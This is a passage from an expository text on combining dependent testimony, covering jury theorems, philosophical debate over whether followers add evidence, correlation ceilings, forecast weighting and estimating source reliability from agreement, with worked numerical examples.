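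Their solution, in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013), is to keep problem-conditional independence and weaken competence to the tendency to competence described earlier. For example, problems where voters have r = 0.8 must be at least as likely as problems where they have r = 0.2. The paper proves that large crowds are then fallible but do better than small groups. In the simplest case, voters have reliability r above one half on easy problems and 1 − r on hard ones, and the majority's accuracy approaches the share of easy problems as the group grows. In the scan hospital, which fits this description, one doctor is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 85% of the time, and no panel can exceed 87.5%.

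Without the symmetry between easy and hard problems, a larger panel can do worse even when most problems are easy and the average doctor is competent. Suppose doctors are right 95% of the time about the 60% of patients whose cases are easy, and 45% of the time about the rest. A single doctor is then right 75% of the time, but a huge panel is right only 60% of the time, because it is almost always wrong about the hard cases. Whether a real group resembles the scan hospital or this one depends on how misleading its shared evidence is when it misleads, which the theorem does not determine.

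### Whether followers add anything

Philosophers have disagreed about how much a listener should learn from someone whose opinion comes entirely from someone else. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers whether a novice faced with two disagreeing experts should side with the one who has more supporters. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, so a rule that gives weight to everyone who does better than chance would count each of them in full.

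Let H be the claim, L the leader's assertion of it and F the follower's. Goldman's argument starts from an identity that holds whether or not the two are independent:

P(L and F | H) / P(L and F | not H) = [P(L | H) / P(L | not H)] × [P(F | L and H) / P(F | L and not H)].

The first factor on the right is the leader's likelihood ratio, and the second is what the follower adds. The argument then has three steps:

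1. A follower's agreement should change the listener's odds only by the second factor.
2. An uncritical follower is as likely to repeat the leader's claim when it is false as when it is true.
3. The second factor is therefore 1, and the follower adds nothing.

A follower who repeats only 80% of what the leader says, or 40%, also adds nothing if the percentage is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree when the leader is right. Goldman says this can happen when the follower has a separate route to the answer, like another eyewitness, or hears the leader's reasons and looks for flaws in them.

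Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing, and says that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language survey of the dispute, identifies this assumption as the claim that the follower's agreement leaves the probability of the expert's claim unchanged. Coady objects that people may have good reasons for choosing whom to follow. Sensible people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, an ability he calls meta-expertise. They repeat only what the meteorologist says within the meteorologist's field.

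Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 for a similar conclusion, with a dilemma about people who are equally well informed and equally rational. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates the argument with a logic exam in which Chad takes his answer from Beth. If Chad does this autonomously, he has considered whether Beth is reliable or whether her answer is plausible, and his agreement adds some support. If he copies blindly, he does not meet the minimum standard for rational belief, so he is not Beth's equal and the case has no bearing on agreement among equals. Lackey concludes that neither case requires a principle that dependent opinions don't count. On this view, blind copying should be rare among real experts, since an expert who never assessed a source would hardly be an expert. Lackey also thinks that two experts who rely partly on the same new book should both count, because each brings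 their own expertise to reading it.

Barnett gives two replies to Lackey's dilemma. The first is that it depends on what makes two people equals. If equals are people who are equally likely to be right, then a student who copies everything from Beth is her equal, so something else must explain why the copied answers add nothing. The second reply is an example with no copying. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When Dawn calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, a listener should consider both answers equally likely. All the judges are rational, and those who use the strut may have discovered the method separately, but their opinions together provide no more evidence than one of them alone.

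Barnett therefore defines dependence by what the listener should have expected. Chad's opinion is completely dependent on Beth's if, before hearing either opinion, the listener could rationally be certain that Chad would hold his opinion given that Beth held hers. Barnett defines complete independence as the conditional independence used in earlier sections, but makes it explicitly relative to a listener.

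Barnett's definition of complete dependence explains why blind copying adds nothing, but on its own it does not cover every opinion that adds nothing. In one of his examples, Chad rolls a die, copies Beth unless it lands on six, and gives the opposite answer if it does. Nobody could be certain that he would agree with her, but a listener who has already heard Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether the die landed on six. Barnett treats this case separately, as a mixture of dependence and noise. Goldman's second factor covers it directly, because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong.

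### Disciples and fellow students

The first case is a disciple who never examines the leader's claims but chooses leaders with some care. Suppose the leader is equally likely to have r = 0.9 or to be a randomiser. The disciple follows a reliable leader 80% of the time and a randomiser 40% of the time, and otherwise stays silent. The leader's assertion moves a listener from even odds to 2.3 to 1 that the claim is true, and the disciple's repetition raises the odds to 3.3 to 1.

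So Coady is right that this disciple adds something. But Goldman's identity still holds, and the disciple is not a non-discriminating reflector. If the claim is false, the leader is more likely to be a randomiser, whom the disciple would have been less likely to follow. The disciple therefore meets Goldman's condition, though in a way Goldman did not describe, since this disciple would never notice a reliable leader's mistake. Step 2 would be wrong if it assumed that anyone who accepts a leader's views without checking them is equally likely to repeat true and false ones, because that does not follow when the listener is unsure about the leader.

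The disciple's agreement is evidence only about the leader's reliability, so its effect is limited. Any number of such disciples, each choosing separately, can at most convince the listener that the leader has r = 0.9, which gives odds of 9 to 1. If the listener already knows the leader has r = 0.9, the disciple's agreement adds nothing.

Barnett makes the same distinction with a version of the exam in which Chad copies Beth only if he judges her to be reliable. If we don't know what he decided, his matching answer is evidence that he approved of her. If we already know that he approved, his approval is a reason to trust Beth's answer, but his copying it adds nothing. His approval would be equally good evidence if he were ill and missed the exam. Chad's agreement can add more if he checks the answer itself. If Beth is right five times in six and Chad would catch half of her mistakes, his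 agreement doubles the odds that she is right, from 5 to 1 to 10 to 1.

On all of these views, an uncritical disciple, who would follow any leader and repeat anything, adds no evidence. Goldman explains this by the second factor being 1, Barnett by the listener's ability to predict the agreement, and Lackey by the disciple's irrationality. Coady's argument for counting followers does not apply, because this disciple has no meta-expertise.

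Two students of one teacher are a different case, because neither gets an answer from the other. Barnett's teacher explains some topics well and others confusingly, so the students tend to get the same questions right. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on the well-taught half of the course and 60% of the time on the rest. The first student's answer gives odds of 3 to 1, and the second student's agreement multiplies them by 2.3, whereas an independent student of the same overall reliability would multiply them by 3. All four philosophers can accept that the second student adds some evidence. Coady's point about choosing whom to follow hardly applies here, since the students may not have chosen their teacher. If the teacher gave them a fallible method that they can't misapply, they are like the people who watch how chickens strut, and the second student adds nothing. This is a problem for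 Lackey, because both students may be entirely rational.

Goldman's test therefore gives the right answer in each case, as long as the probabilities include the listener's uncertainty about the leader. The remaining disagreement is largely about how discerning real followers are. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, is persuaded by the case for meta-expertise in climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their view that people are warming the planet, they would be well placed to judge which colleagues to rely on. He is not persuaded by Coady's similar argument that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people pass on what seems plausible to them. Members of a group with the same false beliefs will find the same false rumours plausible, as anti-Semitic populations in medieval Europe did with stories of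 ritual murder. By contrast, research since the 1940s has found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate. People at work often know who is reliable and have something to lose by being wrong.

Alexandra's objection also applies to disciples. If a thousand people chose the same leader because they all admire confidence, their number is little evidence that the leader is reliable. A novice therefore has to ask whether the followers chose independently as well as carefully. Goldman rejects the suggestion, which he credits to the philosopher John Pollock, that we may presume experts are independent until we have evidence that they are not. He replies that people who work in one field very often have teachers or other influences in common, and that a novice can know this without knowing who influenced whom. This seems right, but it justifies only some discount, and the size of the discount depends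 on how those influences work.

### Independence relative to what the listener knows

A source can only be independent of some other source, although people often speak of an "independent source" as if independence, like accuracy, were a property of a single source. Dependence can also vary from question to question for the same two people. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad copies Beth's answer when she marks it as one of her most confident, and otherwise works the problem out himself. Because his answer depends completely on hers for some questions and not for others, Barnett concludes that we should assess particular opinions for dependence, rather than the people who hold them.

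How much a listener learns from a source also depends on which other reports the listener has heard, not only on how the source reached its opinion. Suppose Dawn asks three friends who work separately and adopts the majority's answer. A listener who has heard only one of the friends can learn a good deal from Dawn, who is probably more reliable than any of them. A listener who has heard all three learns nothing from her, because the listener could already have worked out her answer from theirs.

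Finally, independence depends on what else the listener knows. In the training hospital, the doctors' reports are independent for a colleague who knows whether the diagnostic rule suits this patient. The same reports are dependent for a relative who doesn't know this, so the relative should treat the doctors' agreement with more caution. Further knowledge can also create dependence. The two agents' opinions, for example, are independent until the listener learns whether the suspects met. The arrows in the diagram are the same for every listener because they describe how the reports came about, but whether one report is informative about another depends on which nodes the listener has observed.

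## How much dependent reports are worth

If two friends repeat the same radio forecast perfectly, their reports together give a listener no more evidence than the forecast itself. Most people repeat things imperfectly, so a second friend's report adds some evidence even if both heard the same broadcast. In an example from Pilditch and colleagues, a weather report is right 80% of the time, and each friend passes it on correctly 80% of the time. One friend, Alex, is right if the forecast was right and Alex repeated it correctly, or if the forecast was wrong and Alex repeated it incorrectly. This gives r = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so Alex's storm prediction raises a listener's probability of a storm from 50% to 68%.

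Jessie now predicts a storm too. If Jessie heard a separate forecast of the same quality, the listener multiplies the odds by 0.68/0.32 a second time and reaches 82%. If both friends heard the same forecast, the listener has to average over whether it predicted a storm. When a storm is coming, the chance that both friends predict one is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52. When no storm is coming, it is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. The odds are 0.52 to 0.16, or 3.25 to 1, which is a probability of 76%.

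One advantage of a shared forecast is that the listener can be surer of what it predicted, because two people have reported on it. The probability that Alex's forecast predicted a storm is 94% if Jessie heard the same forecast and 86% if Jessie heard a different one. But in the second case two forecasts probably agree, which is stronger evidence of a storm than greater certainty about a single forecast.

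Some writers on argumentation recommend a simpler rule, under which independent testimony is as strong as its strongest part and dependent testimony is as strong as its weakest. With two equally good reports, the listener would stay at 68% whether or not the reports were independent. Pilditch and colleagues reject the rule for both kinds of testimony.

### The ceiling from shared evidence

If n friends all predict a storm after hearing one forecast, the odds of a storm are (4^(n+1) + 1) to (4^n + 4). These odds approach 4 to 1 as n grows.

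| Friends who predict a storm | Each heard a separate forecast | All heard the same forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 82% | 76% |
| 3 | 91% | 79% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | just under 80% |
| no end of them | certainty | 80% |

Enough friends can tell the listener exactly what the forecast said, but the forecast is right only 80% of the time. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls the general principle "no-minting": reports based solely on a body of evidence cannot together contain more information about the truth than that evidence does. Unlike the ceiling for water-testing strips from one maker, which came from doubt about the colour key, this ceiling remains even if the listener knows exactly how reliable the forecast and every friend are.

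Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved a version of this for juries. Jurors usually see only what the court shows them and are legally required to ignore anything else. In the model, the truth therefore affects the votes only through a shared body of evidence. Each possible body of evidence has an ideal verdict, which a perfect interpreter would reach from that evidence alone, and each juror has a better than even chance of reaching it. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal verdict, so its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, as in the scan hospital.

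The theorem also limits what a court can conclude from a unanimous vote. Let g be the probability that the evidence points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and f the probability that it does so if the defendant is innocent. After a unanimous "guilty" from a very large jury, the odds of guilt approach the prior odds times g/f. Suppose the prior odds are even and the court convicts only if the probability of guilt exceeds 95%. If g is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the probability of guilt cannot exceed 90%, so the court should not convict however many jurors agree. If g is only 0.6 but f is 0.01, the limit is 60 to 1, or 98%, which is enough to convict. Evidence that often misses guilt can therefore still support a conviction if it very rarely points to guilt when the defendant is innocent.

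The size of the majority matters little. In the simplest version of the model, every juror has the same chance, say 60%, of reaching the ideal verdict on any evidence. A 60 to 40 split in a huge jury then supports the same conclusion as a unanimous vote, because either result shows which verdict is ideal given the evidence.

### The effective number of sources

For sources that estimate a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, there is a simple measure of what dependence costs. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources can be equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case there are k unbiased sources whose errors are normally distributed with the same variance σ², and any two sources' errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated,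 and a correlation of 1 means that they are identical. The average of the k estimates then has an error variance of

(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The bracket would be 1 if the sources were independent. The extra term comes from the pairs of sources, whose shared errors do not cancel when the listener averages. The effective number of sources is therefore

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

which approaches 1/ρ as k grows. With ρ = 0.3, 32 sources are worth about 3.1 independent ones, and no number of sources is worth more than 3.33.

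| Correlation ρ | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | No end of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, say that one more correlated expert is usually worth "very little". Even weak correlation has a large effect in big samples. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which applies the formula to repeated scientific trials, points out that at ρ = 0.1 a hundred trials and a thousand are each worth about ten independent ones. A reader who sees only the number of positive results cannot notice this.

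The ceiling depends on how much of the error is common to all the sources. If many people read one rain gauge, and the gauge's error and each person's reading error have the same variance, then half of each report's error variance comes from the gauge, so ρ = 0.5. Averaging removes the reading errors but leaves the gauge's error, so the crowd is worth no more than two independent reports. If the readers also share a bad habit that gives their reading errors a correlation of 0.7, some of the reading error remains too, and the ceiling falls to about 1.2 reports.

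Bara derives this lower ceiling and finds a correlation of about 0.72 between the errors a language model makes when it reads the same document repeatedly. A method that treated the model's reports as independent became overconfident. Its stated ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports from the same document.

Clemen and Winkler's formula is less accurate for yes-or-no reports. When Alex and Jessie repeat one forecast, the correlation between whether Alex is right and whether Jessie is right is 0.26. The formula then counts two friends as 1.58 independent ones, close to the true figure of 1.56 for two who agree. But as the number of friends grows, the formula's count approaches 3.8, about twice the true limit for friends who all agree. Their agreement can give odds of at most 4 to 1, the same as 1.84 independent agreeing reports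 at r = 0.68.

The correlation also does not determine whether a very large majority will be right. In 1992 Ladha studied voters whose opinions depend partly on a few dominant schools of thought. According to Dietrich and List, this model and others like it keep Condorcet's conclusion that the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as the number of voters grows, so long as the votes are not too highly correlated. Dependence in these models makes accuracy rise more slowly as voters are added.

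If voters with reliability r = 0.8 each copy an opinion leader a quarter of the time, the correlation between any two voters' correctness is 0.06, but the majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be right. If the same correlation came from one shared forecast, the majority would be right only 97% of the time.

### When a good source gets a negative weight

So far the sources have been equally good. When they are not, correlation can give the weaker one a negative weight. Suppose two unbiased thermometers have typical errors of 2 degrees and 1 degree, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the weights must add up to 1, the weight that minimises the variance of the combined error is, for the worse thermometer,

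(1² − 0.8 × 2 × 1) / (2² + 1² − 2 × 0.8 × 2 × 1) = −0.6/1.8 = −1/3,

and the better thermometer gets 4/3. If the worse one reads 24 degrees and the better one 21, the best estimate is (4/3) × 21 − (1/3) × 24 = 20 degrees, which is lower than both readings.

The best estimate is below both readings because the two thermometers usually err in the same direction, and the worse one errs further. When the worse thermometer gives the higher reading, both are probably too high. On average, the better thermometer's error is a third of the gap between the two readings, so the listener should subtract one degree from its reading of 21, which gives 20.

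The worse thermometer is useful here because its errors are so similar to the better one's. The better thermometer alone has an error variance of 1. The best combination of the two reduces this to 0.8, but a simple average raises it to 2.05. An independent thermometer with the same 2-degree error would get a weight of +1/5 and would also reduce the variance to 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the worse thermometer is zero, so it adds nothing.

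Something similar can happen with yes-or-no reports. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time, and a novice makes every mistake the expert makes and some others. When the expert is right, the novice agrees 70% of the time. The novice is therefore right 63% of the time, and a listener who hears only the novice should move towards what the novice says. But if the listener has already heard the expert, the novice's agreement lowers the odds that the expert is right from 9 to 1 to 6.3 to 1. The novice's disagreement proves that the expert is right, since the novice never avoids the expert's mistakes.

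An anti-reliable source has a negative log-odds weight regardless of which other sources have reported, whereas the novice and the worse thermometer have positive weights when used alone. Their weights become negative only when a better source with the same faults also reports.

Forecasters seldom use negative weights. According to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025), most studies require the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. *Too similar to combine?* says the usual practice is to ignore negative weights or set them to zero, and concludes that this has merits but is not optimal. One merit is that it protects against a wrong estimate of the correlation. If the thermometers' correlation is really 0.5, the weights of −1/3 and 4/3 give a variance of 1.33, whereas the better thermometer alone gives 1. With these weights,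 the combination beats the better thermometer only if the true correlation is above about 0.69. So a negative weight makes sense for instruments with a long joint record, but is risky for two experts whose errors the listener has seen only a few times.

### When dependence helps

Dependence makes agreement between sources less valuable if they tend to make the same mistakes, and more valuable if their errors tend to go in opposite directions. Two equally good estimates whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 are worth 2/(1 − 0.5), or four, independent ones, because much of the error cancels in the average. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, describes m dependent experts as worth k independent ones, where k is at most m. That limit holds for positively correlated errors, and high correlation is, as Jacobs says, typical of expert opinion. Large groups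 also have little room for negative correlation. If every pair among n sources has the same correlation, it cannot be below −1/(n − 1), which is −0.01 for 101 sources.

Shapley and Grofman give an extreme example with votes. One of three voters is always wrong, and the other two are each right, say, 90% of the time, independently of each other. Nobody knows which voter is which, so each has r = 0.6. Three independent voters with r = 0.6 would reach a correct majority 65% of the time, but these three do so 81% of the time because their mistakes seldom coincide. A two-to-one vote gives odds of 4.5 to 1 that the majority is right, while a unanimous vote is certain to be wrong, since one voter always is. The best rule is to follow the majority when the vote is split and do the opposite when it is unanimous, which succeeds 82% of the time.

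No weighted vote can produce that rule. Shapley and Grofman prove that if the voters are statistically interchangeable, a weighted vote is optimal only if the larger side is more likely to be right at every possible split. They also consider nine voters in three independent trios of this kind. A simple majority of all nine is right 88.6% of the time. Taking the majority within each trio, and then the majority of the three results, raises this to 90.5%. When each voter is right half the time, one trio alone (56.2%) does better than a simple majority of all nine (53.4%), and voting by trios (59.4%) does better than either.

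#### One instrument or two

Scientists usually prefer varied evidence, such as positive results from two instruments rather than two positives from one. Pilditch and colleagues cite a result from Bovens and Hartmann's 2003 book that this preference is sometimes wrong. Other things being equal, two instruments provide more confirmation, but a second positive from the same instrument makes it more likely that the instrument works, which strengthens the first result too.

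Bovens and Hartmann's model of a source, which is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, shows when this second effect is larger. As before, p is the probability that the instrument is reliable and a is the probability that a randomiser says "yes". Two positives multiply the odds of the claim by

1 + p/((1 − p)a²) if they come from one instrument, and

(1 + p/((1 − p)a))² if they come from two.

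Two positives from one test kit can be stronger evidence than one positive from each of two separate kits. If each kit has a 20% chance of being reliable (p = 0.2) and an unreliable kit gives a positive at random 20% of the time (a = 0.2), the two positives multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 7.25 with one kit and by 5.06 with two. An unreliable kit gives two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so the repeated result is good evidence that the kit works. If p is 0.6 instead, the listener already mostly trusts the kit, and separate kits give stronger evidence, multiplying the odds by about 72 rather than 39.

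Repeating the test with the same instrument is better than using a second one when p + (1 − p)a, the chance that an instrument gives a positive if the claim is true, is below one half. This exception is fairly narrow. If errors are equally likely in both directions and the listener's expected trust is above one half, a second source that agrees is always worth more than a repeated report, unless the listener is already certain how reliable the first source is. The result also requires a faulty instrument to produce each answer independently. A jammed kit gives the same answer twice, so if jamming is the only fault the listener fears, a repeated positive adds nothing to the 2.25 from the first.

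#### A source who has consulted another

Sources who confer can also be more informative than sources who don't. In a 2020 study, Pilditch and colleagues found that this depends on whether the sources agree or disagree, or whether only the source who received the other's view has reported. They also found that people without training do not realise that dependence can be an advantage.

Two doctors illustrate all of these situations. Doctor A is right 80% of the time. Doctor B's own tests are conclusive for half the patients and give the right answer only 60% of the time for the other half. B alone is therefore also right 80% of the time. Suppose B instead adopts A's diagnosis whenever B's own tests are inconclusive. The table gives the odds of disease for a patient who began at even odds and doesn't know whether B's tests were conclusive.

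| Reports the patient has heard | B works alone | B consults A when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Only B's, for disease | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Both, for disease | 16 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| A for disease, B against | 1 to 1 | certainly no disease |

Agreement between the doctors is weaker evidence after B consults A, because B may have repeated A's opinion. But B's opinion alone is stronger evidence, since it draws on both doctors' evidence. If the doctors disagree, B is right, because B departs from A only when B's tests are conclusive. Over all patients, someone who hears both doctors and acts on the more probable answer is right 90% of the time if B consults A, and 80% of the time if B works alone. Consultation helps because B knows which of B's own results are weak, and the patient can't tell this from a bare "yes" or "no".

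### Counting each origin once

A common remedy for double counting is to find out where reports come from and count each origin once. This is right for copies but too strict when the sources also have evidence of their own. Suppose Alex and Jessie have both seen a forecast that supports a storm by 4 to 1. Alex has also seen clouds that support it by 2 to 1, and Jessie has an independent indication that supports it by 3 to 1. From an even prior, Alex reaches odds of 8 to 1 and Jessie reaches 12 to 1. Multiplying these gives 96 to 1, which counts the forecast twice. Listening only to Jessie gives 12 to 1, which ignores the clouds Alex saw. The right answer is 24 to 1, which the listener gets by multiplying the two odds and dividing once by the forecast's 4. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies problems like this, in which experts' opinions are dependent because they share some information.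 To do the division, the listener must know how strongly the shared information supported the claim, and people seldom mention this when they state an opinion.

Shapley and Grofman suggest an approximate method that needs less detail. The listener sorts the voters into blocs so that errors are correlated within blocs but not between them, finds the best rule inside each bloc, and then weights each bloc by its own accuracy. They expect this to work well even if the blocs are slightly correlated. In the storm example, a large crowd that heard one forecast is a bloc with an accuracy of 80%, so it should get a weight of 6 decibans, while Alex alone should get 3.3. Treating the crowd as a single friend would give it about half the right weight, but treating a hundred friends as a hundred forecasts would be a far worse mistake.

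Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exactly how much is lost by following the rule in a simple setting. A claim is true or false, and two independent sources each issue three reports on it, every one with r = 0.65. The researchers varied the correlation between the correctness of reports from the same source. The value of three agreeing reports from one source falls from 3 independent reports at zero correlation, where they share only a label, to 1 at full correlation, where they are copies.

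The last three columns of the table show the error of different rules, measured as the average squared distance from the correct probability. This is also how much each rule adds to the expected Brier score.

| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Cost of counting every report | Cost of using only the first report | Cost of counting each source's majority once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
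| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second agreeing report from a source is worth about half an independent report, and the third is worth less than a fifth. Using only each source's first report is worse than counting every report in full at this correlation, but better at 0.6. Taking the majority of each source's reports loses much less accuracy than using only the first, which may disagree with the others. If a source's reports split two to one, a "yes" and a "no" cancel exactly and leave one report for the majority side, so the majority rule gives split sources the correct weight at every level of dependence. Its only error is giving too little weight to sources whose reports all agree.

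At a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of agreeing reports from one source is worth only 1.77 independent reports. Counting the source once therefore understates the evidence by at most 0.77 of a report, while counting every report overstates it more as reports accumulate. This makes counting each source once a sensible safeguard against many people repeating one story. The rule suits the training hospital less well, because the doctors there share a teacher but run separate tests, and it is wrong for separate investigations that share only a label.

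Shao and colleagues also gave these problems to language models, with a full description of how the reports arose. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without help. When told to use only each source's earliest report, they applied this rule every time, which raised their error by 0.044 at zero correlation and made no difference at full correlation. Claude Haiku 5.5 normally gave agreeing reports too much weight, so the same instruction raised its error by 0.030 at zero correlation but lowered it by 0.030 at full correlation. GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the prior and seldom applied the rule correctly, yet the instruction lowered its error at zero correlation by 0.014. A different note, which warned against both over-counting and under-counting but gave no numbers, never raised any of these four models' errors by more than 0.0002.

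## What agreement reveals about reliability and copying

A listener needs to know how reliable each source is to weight it correctly, and which reports share an origin to count each origin only once. Often the listener knows neither and cannot check any answers. But if the same sources have answered many questions, the pattern of agreement between them gives some information about both.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

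Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate error rates for entries in a patient's record when nobody knows the true answer. Their data included five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the model. Each patient belongs to one true category, each rater has a table showing how often they give each rating to patients in each category, and the ratings are independent once the true category is fixed.

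The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm fits this model by repeating two steps. It can start by treating the majority's rating of each patient as true and estimating every rater's error rates from those ratings. It then uses the error rates to recalculate the probability of each category for each patient, giving more weight to the more accurate raters. It re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities and continues until the estimates barely change. The result can depend on the starting guess, because the algorithm may stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

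A simpler method works for yes-or-no questions whose true answers are evenly split between "yes" and "no". It codes "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, for both the true answers and the reports. Each report then equals the true answer multiplied by +1 if the source is right and by −1 if it is wrong. When the listener multiplies two sources' reports on the same question, the true answer cancels out because its square is 1. The product is therefore +1 if both sources are right or both are wrong, and −1 if only one is right.

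A source's right-or-wrong factor has an average of r − (1 − r), or 2r − 1. If the sources are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

average product of two sources' reports = (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1).

The left-hand side is the share of questions on which the sources agree minus the share on which they disagree, so the listener can calculate it without knowing the correct answers.

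Two sources give only one equation for two unknown reliabilities, but three sources form three pairs and so give three equations. If m₁₂ is the average product for sources 1 and 2, and so on, then

(2r₁ − 1)² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃.

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula to combine rough automatic labels for training data, such as labels made by searching television captions for a politician's name. Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 62% of questions, 1 and 3 on 56%, and 2 and 3 on 54%. The average products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, so (2r₁ − 1)² is 0.36. If source 1 is better than chance, its reliability is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for source 2 and 0.6 for source 3.

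These estimates need a long record, especially if some sources are close to chance. With 600 questions, the typical sampling error in each average product is about 0.04. If the third product came out at 0.04 instead of 0.08, the estimate for source 1 would be 0.92, and at 0.12 it would be 0.74. If source 3 were a randomiser, the formula would divide zero by zero. With more than three sources, Fu and colleagues calculate each reliability from every suitable trio and take the mean or median.

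The method also works in a modified form when the true answers are not evenly split. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, use the covariance, which is the average product minus the product of the two averages. They prove that for two independent sources it equals

(2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)(1 − b²),

where π is a source's balanced accuracy and b is the share of true "yes" answers minus the share of true "no" answers. If storms come one day in ten, the last factor is 0.36 for every pair, so the listener can still rank the sources without knowing how common storms are. In simulations with 100 sources, 600 questions and balanced accuracies spread between 0.3 and 0.8, the ranking put the best source among the top five more than 99% of the time.

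Three is also the minimum number of sources when each has its own sensitivity and specificity. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data. With two observers, there are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence of the disease) but only three independent frequencies. With three observers, there are seven of each.

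### The mirror image

The three-source formula gives the square of 2r − 1, so it doesn't determine whether 2r − 1 is positive or negative. Because all three average products in the example are positive, 2r − 1 must have the same sign for all three sources. The reliabilities are therefore either 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, or 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

The listener can't tell the two sets apart by asking more questions, because both imply the same frequency for every possible pattern of reports. Sources with the first set of reliabilities behave on a true claim as sources with the second set behave on a false one, and true and false claims are equally common. The listener can learn how far each source's reliability is from chance, but not whether it is above or below.

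Agreement alone can't show which sources are better than chance, so a further assumption is needed. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most sources are better than chance, while Fu and colleagues assume that sources are better than chance on average. These assumptions usually agree, but they can conflict. If three sources have r = 0.55 and two have r = 0.1, most are better than chance, but their average is below one half. Replacing each r with 1 − r gives three sources with r = 0.45 and two with r = 0.9, so most are worse than chance, but their average is above one half. When the data fit both sets of values, the first assumption selects the first set and the second selects the other, which leads to opposite answers on every question.

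A Bayesian listener chooses between the mirror images by their prior probabilities. If the listener applies the trust density 2r to each of the three sources separately, the odds in favour of the more reliable set are (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4), or 14 to 1, however long the record is. Pullin and colleagues describe their software's default prior as a "weakly held belief" that raters do better than a coin flip. For these three sources, that prior gives odds of more than 4,000 to 1, because it applies separately to each rater's sensitivity and specificity.

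Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that learning one source is anti-reliable would not make the others more likely to be. This assumption is false for water-testing strips that share a colour key, since an error in the key could make them all anti-reliable. The general arguments for presuming that testimony is better than chance therefore help most with sources that could not all be wrong for the same reason.

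Some outside facts can also break the tie. A listener who knows that storms occur on one day in ten can expect a source with r = 0.8 to predict them on 26% of days and one with r = 0.2 to predict them on 74%. One checked answer that all three sources got right would multiply the odds for the more reliable set by 14.

### When agreement comes from copying

The formula also assumes that sources agree only because each responds to the truth. Suppose one source has r = 0.8 and two others, identical copies of each other, have r = 0.6. The good source agrees with each copy on 56% of questions, so the average product of their answers is 0.12. The copies always agree, so their average product is 1. For each copy, the formula gives (2r − 1)² = 0.12 × 1/0.12 = 1, so its estimated reliability is 1 instead of 0.6. For the good source, it gives 0.12 × 0.12/1 = 0.0144, so its estimated reliability is 0.56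 instead of 0.8.

Even partial copying distorts the estimates badly:

| Relation between the two weaker sources | Estimate for the source with r = 0.8 | Estimate for each source with r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| One copies the other half the time | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Identical | 0.56 | 1.00 |

A listener who used the estimates in the last row would always follow the copies, and would be right 60% of the time instead of 80%. Assuming that sources beat chance does not help, because all the estimates in the table are above one half.

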